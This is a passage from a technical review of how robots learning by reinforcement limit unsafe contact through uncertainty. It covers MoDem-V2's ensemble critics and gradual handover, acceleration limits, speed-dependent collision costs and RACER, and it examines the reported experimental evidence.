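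At 12.5 decisions per second, 100,000 steps take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table shows what the schedule implies, counting only the time when the robot is acting.

| Interaction time | Steps | Chance that the planner acts | Average run of planner decisions | Planner's share of all decisions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 | 5% |
| 1 hour | 45,000 | 45% | 1.8 | 22.5% |
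| 2 hours | 90,000 | 90% | 10 | 45% |

The schedule controls both how often the planner acts and how long it acts without interruption. At 13 minutes, the cloned policy usually regains control after one planned action. At two hours, the planner keeps control for an average of ten decisions, or 0.8 seconds.

The real training runs probably ended before the handover finished. Lancaster and colleagues report about two hours of online data or less in their results, and an hour or less in their discussion. Under the listed schedule, the cloned policy would still make more than half of the decisions after one hour and one in ten after two hours.

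This limits how much of the robot's early safety can come from disagreement. In the first 13 minutes, the penalty applies to only about 500 of 10,000 decisions. Early on, when MoDem faulted, MoDem-V2 relies almost entirely on the cloned policy. Over a one-hour run, more than three quarters of the decisions don't involve the penalty. The penalty becomes important later, when the planner acts often enough to carry the robot away from the demonstrations.

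### Uncertain value and predicted force

MoDem-V2 has five actors and five critics but only one encoder, one dynamics model and one reward predictor. For a given plan, the predicted rewards are therefore the same in all five returns. Only the last term differs, so

standard deviation of the returns = γ⁵ × standard deviation of the critics' estimates.

Since γ⁵ is about 0.77, the penalty is about 7.7 times the critics' disagreement at the end of the plan. An impact halfway through the plan affects the penalty only if it changes the final latent state or action that the critics evaluate.

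Those critics estimate task reward, which on the incline is how long the block will cover the goal. No part of the system predicts contact force or joint torque. The planner therefore penalizes plans whose task value is uncertain, regardless of how hard the contact is.

If all five critics agree that grinding the block against the ramp earns a high return, the plan gets almost no penalty, however large the force. The planner could also avoid lifting the gripper into an unfamiliar part of the empty workspace, where it would touch nothing, if the critics have too little data to agree on the value of that move.

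Disagreement among the critics can also fail to reveal errors in the dynamics model. The model may predict that the gripper will slide over the lower edge of the ramp when it will actually catch there. If the predicted final state looks familiar, the critics will give similar values for a state that the robot will never reach. Several dynamics models, like those in PETS, might have made different predictions at the edge.

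The penalty can still reduce force indirectly. The demonstrator pushed gently, so hard pushes are unfamiliar at first and the critics are likely to disagree about them. This effect weakens as the robot collects its own data, because practice reduces disagreement about hard pushes too. Faults that cut episodes short might teach the critics to give hard pushes a low value, but only after the robot has had such faults.

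Lancaster and colleagues use an indirect signal because, they argue, many hardware limits are hidden in low-level components or lack a suitable sensor, so the learner cannot account for them directly. Where force or torque readings exist, a model could learn to predict them and the planner could penalise high or uncertain forces, though MoDem-V2 does not do this.

### Other ways to apply the penalty

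MoDem-V2 checks for disagreement only at the end of a plan. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, check at every step. Their system controls a real xArm, another seven-jointed arm, from camera images. It first trains on recorded data and then continues learning on the robot. For a plan of h steps, the score is

(r₀ − λu₀) + γ(r₁ − λu₁) + … + γʰ(Q − λuₕ),

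where uₜ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates at step t and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adding up the critics' disagreement along a plan can catch one that passes through an unfamiliar situation and ends in a familiar one. Suppose the critics' standard deviations at the six states of a five-step plan are 0.1, 0.1, 1.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, with the peak where the gripper meets the edge of the ramp. With γ at 0.95, the discounted sum is about 2.5. The final state, the only one MoDem-V2 would count, contributes less than 0.08 of that. However, the sum still measures disagreement about task value, and it can catch the problem only if the single dynamics model predicts that the gripper will reach the edge.

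Feng and colleagues acknowledge that predictions of dynamics and reward can also fail for unfamiliar actions, and that an ensemble of every component might measure uncertainty better. They use several critics instead because these are light enough to run on a real robot and worked well enough in their tests. With 510 candidate plans of five steps each, one dynamics model makes 2,550 predictions per decision, and five would make 12,750. Critics evaluate only the end of each plan, so using five instead of one adds 2,040 evaluations to the original 510.

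On the xArm, after 20 practice trials, Feng and colleagues' method succeeded in 89% of attempts at reaching, 50% at picking up an object and 78% at a kitchen task. An earlier planner without the penalty, trained on the same recorded data and number of practice trials, succeeded in 78%, 28% and 61%. Feng and colleagues also changed how the critics learn and how training samples its data, so the penalty may account for only part of the gain. These success rates don't measure contact force.

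A penalty on disagreement need not keep a robot away from useful actions indefinitely. As the robot explores cautiously and trains on the results, its models disagree less, so the same penalty weight λ permits more actions. This works only if the permitted actions lead gradually to situations the robot has not yet seen.

Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) add an ensemble of dynamics models to a planner from the same family as MoDem's in *EfficientTDMPC*, which they tested only in simulation. Four dynamics models and two critics give eight estimates of each plan's return, so the spread of these estimates can reflect disagreement about both what will happen and how good the outcome would be. One reward predictor and the critics train on the predictions of all four dynamics models, so they learn to compensate for the models' errors. In a separate test on five tasks, adding four dynamics models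 to the earlier planner improved performance over the course of training by 22%.

When the robot acts, this system averages the estimates and applies no penalty for disagreement. It subtracts the penalty only when it plans again from old recordings to produce training targets for the policy. The robot never executes those plans, so real outcomes can't correct overestimates in them as they can when the robot acts. Correcting an overestimate through a bad outcome is harmless in simulation, but with a real arm it may involve a collision.

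The penalty helped only on tasks that can end early, so Evers and colleagues use it only on those tasks. One plausible reason is that an early ending cuts off future reward, so the critics' estimates can reflect the danger. On the incline, a hard push that does not trigger a fault may not reduce the reward at all.

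## Did the cautious planner reduce unsafe contact without slowing learning?

MoDem-V2 does not predict force, so only experiments can show whether its caution prevents hard contact. In simulation, Lancaster and colleagues found that MoDem-V2 had fewer safety violations than MoDem and learned at least as fast. On a real arm, MoDem-V2 learned four tasks, while MoDem faulted too often to train. There is weaker evidence that disagreement between critics made the robot safer. Most of the safety gain seems to come from staying near the demonstrations and handing over control gradually.

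### Four tasks

Lancaster and colleagues built each task both in simulation and with a physical Franka Panda. Besides pushing a block up the incline, the robot has to slide an oblong object across a table to a fixed goal, which they consider the easiest task.

In bin picking, the robot lifts a juice container out of a bin. The container barely compresses when squeezed and takes up about 65% of the gripper's widest opening. This leaves about 17% of the opening on each side when the gripper is perfectly centred, so if the gripper comes down slightly off centre, a finger lands on the container.

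In the hardest task, in-hand reorientation, a ten-joint hand replaces the gripper and turns a water bottle from its side to upright. The thumb and little finger hold the bottle near its cap while the index finger pushes down on it. The bottle falls if the grip is too loose and cannot pivot if it is too tight.

All four tasks use three cameras, ten demonstrations and a sparse reward, as on the incline. Each evaluation covers 30 trials. A hand-written program, rather than a person, supplied the demonstrations for bin picking and the bottle.

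After each bin-picking episode, the real robot checks for success by comparing two photographs of the bin. It moves aside to take the first, then opens its gripper above the bin and takes the second. If the pictures differ enough, the robot was holding the container. Software then goes back through the episode and gives a reward of +1 for every step after the gripper last came within ten centimetres of the table. Checking the gripper's width would be simpler, but its flexible fingertips and loose joints would produce false successes.

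### What counted as a violation

In simulation, violations include joint torques above the manufacturer's limit and forces above 100 newtons. The robot receives no signal when either happens, so it cannot learn directly to avoid them. On the real arm, only hardware faults that require a person to intervene count as violations.

These definitions do not measure the same thing, so a simulated count cannot predict how many faults a real arm would have. The simulated count can also rise without hard contact, because a sudden acceleration through empty space raises torque too. A lower count therefore means less strain on the robot and its surroundings, but some of the reduction may come from smoother motion rather than gentler contact. Severity does not affect the count, since pushes of 101 and 400 newtons both exceed the threshold.

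### Safety and learning speed in simulation

Hansen and colleagues judged the original MoDem by task success and reported that it was 150–250% more successful than earlier methods on sparse-reward tasks. Lancaster and colleagues also measured violations when they compared MoDem-V2 with MoDem and two other methods that use demonstrations.

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) introduced one of these, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient). DAPG first trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations, then improves it by trial and error, without a world model. An extra term in each update keeps the demonstrations in use, because different parts of them help at different stages of learning. For example, a robot learning to hammer cannot use the demonstrated strike until it can pick up the hammer. The other method, FERM (Framework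 for Efficient Robotic Manipulation), also has no world model and learns from camera images.

DAPG had the advantage of receiving measured states, such as the object's position, and dense rewards, such as a score for the distance between gripper and object. Both versions of MoDem still needed far less experience than DAPG. FERM matched the MoDem versions on the two pushing tasks but failed to learn bin picking or in-hand reorientation.

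MoDem and MoDem-V2 both began with few violations, because their cloned policies came from the same demonstrations. When MoDem's planner took control, its violations rose sharply and its success rate fell. MoDem-V2's violations generally stayed lower throughout training. Lancaster and colleagues plot the counts over time and describe the reduction as drastic, but give no percentage.

The caution did not slow learning. MoDem-V2 learned about as efficiently as MoDem on the pushing and picking tasks, apart from MoDem's early drop, and more efficiently on the hand task. This is probably because the demonstrations already reach the goal. With a sparse reward, the robot learns most from attempts that come close to succeeding, and these are easier to find near a demonstration than by searching the whole range of actions. If the demonstrations were poor, or the best solution were very different from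 them, the same caution could slow learning.

The comparison may even favour MoDem, because its learning curves in simulation include data collected after violations, when a real robot might have had to stop. In a separate simulated test on the incline, Lancaster and colleagues ended training once an agent had committed significant violations, so safer agents could learn for longer. Every other method either had its training ended this way or succeeded much less often than MoDem-V2.

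Tuning may have affected these results. Lancaster and colleagues made the handover four times as fast for the simulated incline as for the other tasks. The slower handover might have delayed learning on the incline. If so, whether the cautious planner slows learning depends partly on the handover schedule.

### Why a torque penalty did not help

A simpler way to discourage hard contact is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

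new reward = task reward − λ × torque penalty,

where the torque penalty grows with the joint torques and λ sets its strength. Lancaster and colleagues added this penalty to the original MoDem and tried values of λ across three orders of magnitude. The violations remained very similar to those of the original MoDem. The penalty could reduce torque later in training, but it did not prevent the large spike when the planner took control.

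Increasing λ does not solve this problem because it adds no information about hard pushes. When planning begins, the reward predictor has learned almost entirely from gentle motion, so its estimate of the penalty for a hard push is a guess. Multiplying λ by ten multiplies the true penalty by ten, but it also magnifies the prediction errors. The planner then tends to pick actions whose penalty the predictor underestimates.

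On the hand task, the penalty stopped learning altogether. Lancaster and colleagues do not analyse the cause, but a sparse reward makes this outcome easy to produce. Suppose the robot needs 50 steps, or four seconds, to turn the bottle upright, and each of those steps costs 0.1 in torque penalty. With the discount factor of 0.95, the total penalty is

0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁴⁹) ≈ 1.85.

Even if the robot then earned +1 at every later step with no further penalty, those rewards would be worth at most

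0.95⁵⁰ × 20 ≈ 1.54.

The return for succeeding is therefore negative, and the robot does better by barely moving. A smaller λ would avoid this, but it would also deter hard pushes less.

This experiment shows that a torque penalty cannot replace cautious exploration in the first episodes. Lancaster and colleagues added the penalty only to MoDem, so they did not test whether it helps when combined with cautious exploration. With MoDem-V2, the robot might have gathered examples of moderate torque before the planner gained much control, and the predictor could then have learned from them.

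### Which change made the robot safer?

To find out which parts of MoDem-V2 matter, Lancaster and colleagues added its changes to MoDem separately and trained each version on all four simulated tasks. The gradual handover needs plans drawn from the policy, so the version with the handover includes both changes.

| Version | Plans drawn from the policy | Gradual handover | Ensemble of actors and critics | Violations compared with MoDem |
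|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy centring | Yes | No | No | Fewer on three tasks, more on bin picking |
| Handover | Yes | Yes | No | Fewer on all four |
| Ensemble | No | No | Yes | Fewer on three tasks, more on bin picking |
| MoDem-V2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer on all four |

The handover version was generally safer than the ensemble version but generally needed more experience to learn. All versions roughly matched or improved on MoDem's sample efficiency.

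Comparing the handover version with MoDem-V2 gives the clearest test of the ensemble's effect on safety, because the two differ only in the ensemble. Lancaster and colleagues conclude that MoDem-V2 is as safe as the handover version and as sample-efficient as the ensemble version. By this account, the ensemble mainly improved learning and added little safety once the robot stayed near its demonstrations and the planner took over gradually. This fits the handover schedule, which gives the disagreement penalty little influence early in training.

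The ensemble did reduce violations on three tasks when Lancaster and colleagues added it alone. The disagreement penalty may not account for all of this reduction. Using several actors and critics also reduces overestimation, and a planner that overestimates fewer actions may push less hard even if it ignores disagreement. Setting the weight on disagreement to zero while keeping all five critics would separate the two effects, but Lancaster and colleagues report no such test.

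On bin picking, policy centring alone and the ensemble alone each led to more violations than the original MoDem. This contradicts the project page, where Lancaster and colleagues state that every change reduced violations on every task. The paper's account is more specific and probably more reliable.

The paper does not explain why caution led to more violations on this task. A robot that stays near its demonstrations may reach the bin more often and so have more chances to press on it, while MoDem's wider search may send the gripper away from the bin, where it touches nothing. Counting violations per minute of contact would test this explanation. For example, a robot with 20 violations in ten minutes of contact has two per minute, while one with 40 violations in 40 minutes has twice the total but half the rate.

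If that explanation is right, the extra violations happened because the robot got closer to success, but they would still strain a real arm. Of the partial versions, only the one with the gradual handover reduced violations on bin picking. So neither a narrower search nor an ensemble reliably makes a robot safer on its own, even in simulation.

### Training on the real arm

Beyond its early fault on the incline, the original MoDem frequently broke safety limits on the real arm as soon as its planner took control. Lancaster and colleagues therefore decided that a full evaluation would need too much human intervention.

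MoDem-V2 performed significantly better than its initial cloned policy and, according to Lancaster and colleagues, needed minimal human intervention. They say the robot perfected the incline task. On the bottle task, it reached a 40% success rate after just over an hour of online training.

The bottle task took slightly over an hour, so the larger of the two reported training times, about two hours or less, is safer to use. These figures measure data collection time, so a full working session with resets and evaluations would take longer.

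Each evaluation had 30 trials, so the 40% success rate on the bottle means 12 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. If perfecting the incline means 30 successes out of 30, a policy with a true success rate of 90% would achieve that about 4% of the time. The project page also shows a video of five successes in a row on what appears to be the bottle task. At a 40% success rate, only about 1% of sets of five attempts would all succeed.

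Reporting the best policy biases the result upward. Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 30% throughout training. If researchers evaluated it ten times, with 30 trials each, the best result would average about 43%. Lancaster and colleagues compare the best performance reached during training with that of the initial cloned policy, so some of the apparent gain may come from chance. They also plot performance during training, which makes it easier to tell steady improvement from a lucky evaluation. Retesting the chosen policy in new trials would remove the bias.

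The real-arm experiments show that MoDem-V2 can learn contact-rich tasks from images without constant faults, but not which change made this possible. Lancaster and colleagues did not run DAPG, FERM or the partial versions on the real arm. The handover version would have been a useful comparison because it was already safer than MoDem in simulation. If it had caused no more faults than MoDem-V2 on the real arm, the ensemble would not have been necessary for safety there. They also do not report how many faults MoDem-V2 caused, so readers cannot calculate how much safer it was than MoDem.

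Besides the fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque, the resets removed some dangerous situations. On the flat table, two spring-loaded reels pulled the object back to its starting position after each episode. In bin picking, a hand-written program moved the container if it was pressed against the side of the bin, where the gripper's fingers might have jammed. The arm knocked the bottle over after a success and moved it back towards the centre of the bin when necessary. Without these resets, the robot would have started from a wider range of positions, including some where its demonstrations were little help.

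Lancaster and colleagues list the need for resets and demonstrations as limitations. If engineers can write a program that demonstrates a task, they already have a way to perform it at least some of the time. The bin-picking and bottle experiments therefore test whether a robot can learn safely from a working example more than whether it can safely discover a solution.

### Later work and replication

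*Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of research. Hansen also worked on both versions of MoDem. The new system, DEMO³, divides a long task into stages and learns a denser reward, so the robot receives feedback before it completes the task.

López Escoriza and colleagues report on their project page that DEMO³ was the only method they tested that consistently solved tasks with highly varied starting conditions using fewer than ten demonstrations and 500,000 steps. At MoDem-V2's rate of 12.5 decisions per second, 500,000 steps would take about 11 hours. This result measures sample efficiency and does not test the safety claim. A denser reward might help critics detect a failing push earlier, but a reward for progress can still favour a forceful push that moves the object.

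Two systems move much of the trial and error off the robot. *DexWAC* (2026) trains an actor, a world model and a critic together on robot data. For each short sequence of actions, the world model predicts the latent image and joint readings at the end, along with the reward. The actor can then improve by practising in these predictions, or the critic can choose the best of several actions the actor proposes. *WoVR+* (2026) also trains policies inside a learned world model and evaluates them on real robots in six tasks for one or two arms.

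Imagined practice cannot break a robot, but errors in the world model can lead a policy to make hard contact on a real arm. MoDem-V2 imagines only five steps, then uses its critics to estimate the rest. In a four-stage task, *WoVR+* uses imagined runs of up to 256 frames per stage, which gives errors more time to build up. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but still unsafe for training them, because a policy can exploit its errors. They also note that predicted images can look plausible while getting contact wrong.

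*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) calls direct trial-and-error learning impractical for manipulation because of physical contact, safety constraints and limited data. MoDem-V2 is a partial counterexample. It learned by direct practice on a real arm, but it needed demonstrations and reliable resets.

No other laboratory appears to have published a replication of MoDem-V2's safety result. Feng and colleagues used a similar method in their experiments with the xArm, but their success rates do not show whether penalising disagreement reduced contact force. Lancaster and colleagues released their code, so another group could repeat the simulated comparison. A useful replication on a real arm would count faults for both the handover version and MoDem-V2 over the same number of hours.

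## Can uncertainty limit a robot's speed and acceleration directly?

MoDem-V2 uses disagreement to choose between plans, but it doesn't make unfamiliar motions slower or weaker. Two older methods use uncertainty to limit motion directly. Kahn and colleagues made a drone and a model car slow down where collision predictions were uncertain. Kuo, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Contact-safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tightened a robot arm's acceleration limits where its motion predictions were uncertain. Both methods made contact gentler during learning, although the tests on real machines were small.

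### Learning from slow crashes

Kahn and colleagues wanted the crashes that train their collision predictor to happen at low speeds, at which they are unlikely to do damage. They therefore made the cost of a collision depend on speed:

cost = task cost + P × c × v²,

where P is the estimated probability of a collision during the plan, v is the vehicle's speed at the end of the plan, and c sets how much collisions matter. Kinetic energy also grows with the square of speed, so the formula tracks the energy available to do damage. A crash at 1.6 metres per second costs 16 times as much as one at 0.4.

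The networks that predict collisions are small, with two layers of 40 units. The drone's images are greyscale and only 16 by 16 pixels, and the car's are 32 by 18, so each network receives a few hundred numbers, far fewer than the encoder on the incline. The system runs each bootstrapped network several times with dropout switched on, then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the raw scores. The cautious estimate is

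P = sigmoid(μ + λσ).

The networks normally use the sigmoid to convert a raw score to a probability, and the user chooses λ. If the raw scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, ignoring uncertainty (λ = 0) gives a collision probability of 0.12. Setting λ to 1 raises the raw score to 0 and the probability to 0.50.

Measuring the spread before converting the scores to probabilities makes a large difference. Suppose five networks output raw scores of −16, −13, −10, −7 and −4. Their mean is −10 and their standard deviation is about 4.2. Adding two standard deviations to the mean (λ = 2) and then converting the result to a probability gives a cautious estimate of 18%. Converting each score first and then adding two standard deviations to the mean probability would give only 1.8%, because four of the five probabilities are below 0.1%.

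A simplified example shows how a higher P slows the vehicle. Suppose the task cost is the shortfall from a target speed of 1.6 metres per second, c is 2, and every available plan has the same P. The cost of moving at speed v is then

1.6 − v + 2Pv²,

which is lowest at v = 1/(4P), or at the target speed if that is lower. At P = 0.12 the planner chooses the full 1.6 metres per second. At P = 0.50 it chooses 0.5, which cuts the energy of an impact by about 90% and the peak force by about 69%. Even at P = 1 it would creep forward at 0.25 metres per second. The vehicle can therefore still reach obstacles and collect the gentle collisions it needs for training.

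In the real system, P differs between plans, so uncertainty can also change the robot's direction. The drone's planner compares 190 straight flights at various angles and speeds, and the car's compares 49 curved paths.

### Crash tests with a drone and a car

Kahn and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on both vehicles, with and without the uncertainty term.

| | Simulated drone | Real drone | Real car |
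|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Length of each plan | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Training rounds per run | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Runs per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Effect of the uncertainty term | Slower collisions | Substantially fewer collisions, but slower progress towards the target speed | 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, at similar driving speeds |

The simulated drone had to fly past a single cylinder. With λ = 0, it nearly reached its target speed by the end of training but hit the cylinder at high speed while learning. Raising λ lowered the speed of the collisions, but at large values the drone learned more slowly and never reached the best task performance.

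Any term that raises the estimated risk will discourage speed, so the improvement might have had little to do with uncertainty. To check, Kahn and colleagues replaced λσ with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and worsened its flying. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also much slower. Adding 100 to almost any raw score gives a probability close to 1, so open and blocked paths get nearly the same estimated risk. The standard deviation is more useful because it differs between situations.

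Raising the collision weight c without the uncertainty term did not reduce crashes either. If the network wrongly predicts a collision probability near zero, the cost stays small even with a weight ten times larger. The torque penalty that Lancaster and colleagues added to MoDem had the same weakness.

The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, learned to fly around one obstacle after six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over when a crash was imminent. The software recorded each intervention as a collision, so the collision counts depend partly on the pilot's judgement. In one example run, the drone first flew slowly without hitting anything, then flew faster and collided, and in the next round passed the obstacle at high speed. With λ = 2 it had fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but its final performance was below the best it could have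 achieved.

The car had no demonstrations to learn from and no one to stop it. It could hit obstacles at full speed, and switches on its front bumper recorded each impact. After about 15 minutes of driving, both versions finished almost 70% of their attempts without a collision. The 13% reduction in crashes above 0.6 metres per second is weak evidence, because each version had only two training runs. Even if the version without uncertainty had been in 100 such crashes, a difference between 100 and 87 could easily arise by chance. The drone results are more convincing, but the course had a single obstacle, so they are little evidence of how the drone would fly in cluttered rooms.

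### Tightening an arm's acceleration limits

Kahn and colleagues include uncertainty in the cost function, so the planner can still choose a fast plan if its reward is large enough. Kuo and colleagues instead use uncertainty to set acceleration limits, which the planner cannot exceed however large the reward.

The method uses measured joint angles and velocities, not pixels. Instead of an ensemble, it has a single model, an approximate Gaussian process, that predicts the arm's next position and velocity with a variance for each. The approximation summarises the data in 65 random features, and the computation per prediction grows with the square of the number of features. In an ordinary Gaussian process, it grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. After 1,200 steps the difference is a factor of roughly 340, which makes replanning ten times a second more practical.

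The planner's commands are accelerations. Each command has to lie between two limits that depend on S, the size of the predicted variance in position:

upper limit = K × u_max − T

lower limit = K × u_min − T

K = (1 − β)e^(−αS) + β

T = (1 − e^(−αS)) × γ × velocity.

K narrows the range when uncertainty is high, but never below a fraction β of its normal width. T shifts the range against the direction of motion, and γ sets how strongly the shift depends on velocity. The sensitivity α can take different values in the two formulas. When S is zero, K is 1 and T is 0, so the normal limits apply.

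Kuo and colleagues set the normal limits to −0.2 and 0.2, β to 0.3 and γ to 0.2. Their best setting in simulation had ln α = 6, or α ≈ 403. Consider an arm at rest with S = 0.005. Then αS is about 2.02, e^(−αS) is about 0.13, and

K = 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 ≈ 0.39.

The limit falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. The arm isn't moving, so T is zero and the range stays centred on zero. The next table adds an arm moving at 0.5 radians per second.

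| Variance S | Limits at rest | Limits while moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.0005 | −0.17 to 0.17 | −0.19 to 0.16 |
| 0.005 | −0.08 to 0.08 | −0.17 to −0.01 |

In the bottom row, every permitted command for the moving arm is negative, so the arm has to brake. Narrowing the limits without shifting them can make a fast arm more dangerous, because the planner could still accelerate it. The strongest braking command would also be −0.08 instead of −0.20, so the arm would travel about 2.5 times as far before it stopped.

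### Mixing and scooping

In the main test, a simulated arm with two joints learned to stir a bowl with a stick. The bowl was 24 centimetres wide and held 900 particles with a total mass of nine kilograms. The stick had to follow a circle ten centimetres across, so it would stay clear of the rim if the arm tracked the circle well. Each run had 12 trials of ten seconds, and Kuo and colleagues ran every setting 20 times.

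The planner's objective contained only tracking errors, not the force that a sensor measured on the stick, so any reduction in force had to come from the changed limits. Kuo and colleagues averaged the highest 3%, 5% and 10% of the force readings, which is more informative about damage than an average over all readings.

With ln α = 6 in both formulas, these peak forces were significantly lower than with fixed limits. The arm learned about as fast, reaching an average tracking error below two centimetres within eight trials. It also learned the task in that time with other moderate settings.

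When the sensitivity, ln α in the narrowing formula, was set to an over-cautious 9, the arm never learned to follow the circle. At S = 0.0005, the resting limit is 0.17 with ln α = 6, but only 0.06, close to the minimum, with ln α = 9. At that setting, even slight uncertainty keeps the arm too weak to track its target. Kuo and colleagues recommend starting with overly cautious values and lowering them until the robot behaves as desired, which requires some failed training runs.

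They also tested each mechanism alone and found that the arm needed both of them to explore contact gently. With only the shift, the arm slowed down on entering unfamiliar parts of the bowl but still pushed hard against the rim. The shift depends on velocity, so once the rim stopped the arm, the full acceleration became available again. With only the narrowing, the arm entered unfamiliar areas too fast and could not brake in time.

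To test whether the arm needed a local measure of uncertainty, Kuo and colleagues replaced S with 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps, so the limits relaxed on a fixed schedule. This rule also cut average peak forces well below those of the unrestricted arm, and learning speed was similar. Much of the benefit can therefore come from moving gently early on, regardless of local uncertainty.

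The two versions differed more in later trials. Forces under the count-based rule varied more between runs in trials 8, 9 and 11, which suggests that occasional hard impacts were more likely. After eight trials N is 800, and the count-based formula restores the limits to about 72% of their normal width everywhere, including parts of the bowl that the stick has never visited. Predicted variance can tighten the limits again in those places. However, both versions used the same α even though 1/N and S are on different scales, so a separately tuned count-based rule might have done better.

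Kuo and colleagues repeated the stirring task on a real two-joint arm, using a metal bowl full of cut drinking straws. They measured contact intensity by joint torque and set ln α to 5. Over 15 trials, or two and a half minutes of motion, the cautious arm had significantly lower torques than the unrestricted one, learned at a similar rate and scattered fewer straws.

In the second real-robot task, the arm used four joints and a spoon to move straws from one bowl to another. Both versions made more than six successful scoops within 40 trials, or just under nine minutes of motion. Torques followed a pattern similar to that in the stirring task, and the cautious version again left fewer straws on the table. The tasks suited the method because the reference paths avoided stiff contact and the workspace was small. Kuo and colleagues expect that cautious exploration could slow learning in a larger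 workspace.

### Severity, labels and familiar danger

Both methods reduce how severe a contact would be, which MoDem-V2's critics do not estimate. When the critics disagree about every available plan, MoDem-V2 still executes a weighted average of the plans, and nothing in the method slows the robot down. In the same situation, a vehicle with a speed-dependent cost would slow down, and an arm with uncertainty-dependent limits would have to accelerate less.

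But each method also needs something that MoDem-V2 doesn't. Kahn and colleagues' method needs a collision label. A bumper switch is enough to provide one for a car that should never touch anything, but a robot that pushes a block up an incline has to make contact. Its label would have to separate useful contact from harmful contact, for example by a force threshold or a hardware fault, and the robot would need some examples of harmful contact at low intensity.

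Kuo and colleagues' method doesn't need such a label, but its limits protect the arm only if uncertainty about the arm's position is a usable sign of danger. After the arm has hit the rim several times, its model may accurately predict that the arm will stop there. The variance then falls and the limits relax, although the rim is still just as hard. The arm would also slow down unnecessarily in unfamiliar empty space. Both errors are also possible with MoDem-V2's critics.

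Neither method transfers directly to the incline, because the learner there commands positions and even a slow gripper can press hard. A comparable limit would restrict how far the commanded position can be from the gripper when predictions are uncertain. The allowed range would also need an offset, because the arm has to push steadily to hold the block against gravity. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that limits centred on zero need extra compensation in tasks like this.

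### An ensemble that raises the speed limit

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) combines an ensemble of critics with a speed limit. The learner starts with a low limit and raises it only while the critics predict acceptable outcomes for faster driving.

Each critic predicts a distribution of returns. The system pools these distributions and scores an action by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Suppose four of five critics predict a return of 10, and the fifth predicts equal chances of a return of 10 and a rollover with a return of 0. The pooled mean is 9, which looks safe, but the rollover makes up the worst 10% of the pooled distribution, so the CVaR is 0. Stachowicz and Levine show a simulated rollover in which only one critic predicted the danger and the CVaR dropped sharply while the mean stayed high.

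In simulation they counted rollovers over 250,000 training steps and averaged five runs.

| Version | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
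| RACER without the adaptive limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

Removing the adaptive limit raised the number of rollovers by more than half on both surfaces and barely changed the final speed. Removing epistemic uncertainty raised the number of rollovers further. MoDem-V2 does not test the effect of disagreement on safety as clearly.

Stachowicz and Levine's system failed twice while training on a real one-tenth-scale car, compared with four times for an earlier learning system. Above two metres per second, the new system had no failures and the earlier one had two. The new system was also faster at the end of training, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. These failure counts are too small to settle much, but they agree with the simulations. The car used motion sensors and satellite positioning instead of camera images. The method also requires a set of actions known to be safe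 at the start. Driving slowly is usually safe for a car, but a robot arm can press hard even when it moves slowly.

### Successors in navigation

Much of the later work on collision prediction concerns vehicles. Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022) used dropout to estimate uncertainty in the collision costs that a network predicts from depth images, in *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*. They tested their planner on a small flying robot. Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025) extended this line of work in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*. Their drone completed 12 of 15 flights through very dense undergrowth, compared with 5 of 15 for an earlier system. Its forward speed is fixed, so a high predicted risk changes its path but cannot slow it down.

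Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2025) also linked uncertainty to speed in *MonoMPC*. Their wheeled robot has a single colour camera, and a network uses its images to predict the mean and variance of the smallest distance to an obstacle along a planned path. The planner slows the robot near obstacles and speeds it up in open space. Software produced the training labels by comparing possible paths with laser measurements of the room, so the robot could learn about collisions without having to hit anything. This method works because geometry determines whether a vehicle will hit a box, but it cannot label how hard a gripper will press on a ramp.

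In 60 trials among cardboard boxes, the robot collided in 6.6% of runs at an average speed of 0.32 metres per second. A version with almost no predicted variance collided in 41.5%, though it also drove faster, at 0.52 metres per second. A third version, which learned to predict variance in the standard way, without feedback about collision risk, collided in 28.3% of runs at 0.35 metres per second. Sharma and colleagues found that its variance was often too large, which made free space look dangerous and left the planner without a workable path. The first and third versions drove at nearly the same speed, so slower driving cannot explain most of the gap between them, and the quality of the uncertainty estimate also mattered. The system does not use an ensemble or learn by trial and error on the robot.

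Other systems simply slow down or stop when uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a racing vehicle that slows down when an image classifier is uncertain about the layout of the road ahead. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) generate 128 possible paths for a simulated car, which brakes to a stop when the paths differ too much in speed. On one benchmark this reduced collisions with other vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car also ran out of time more often, which cancelled the gain in its overall score.

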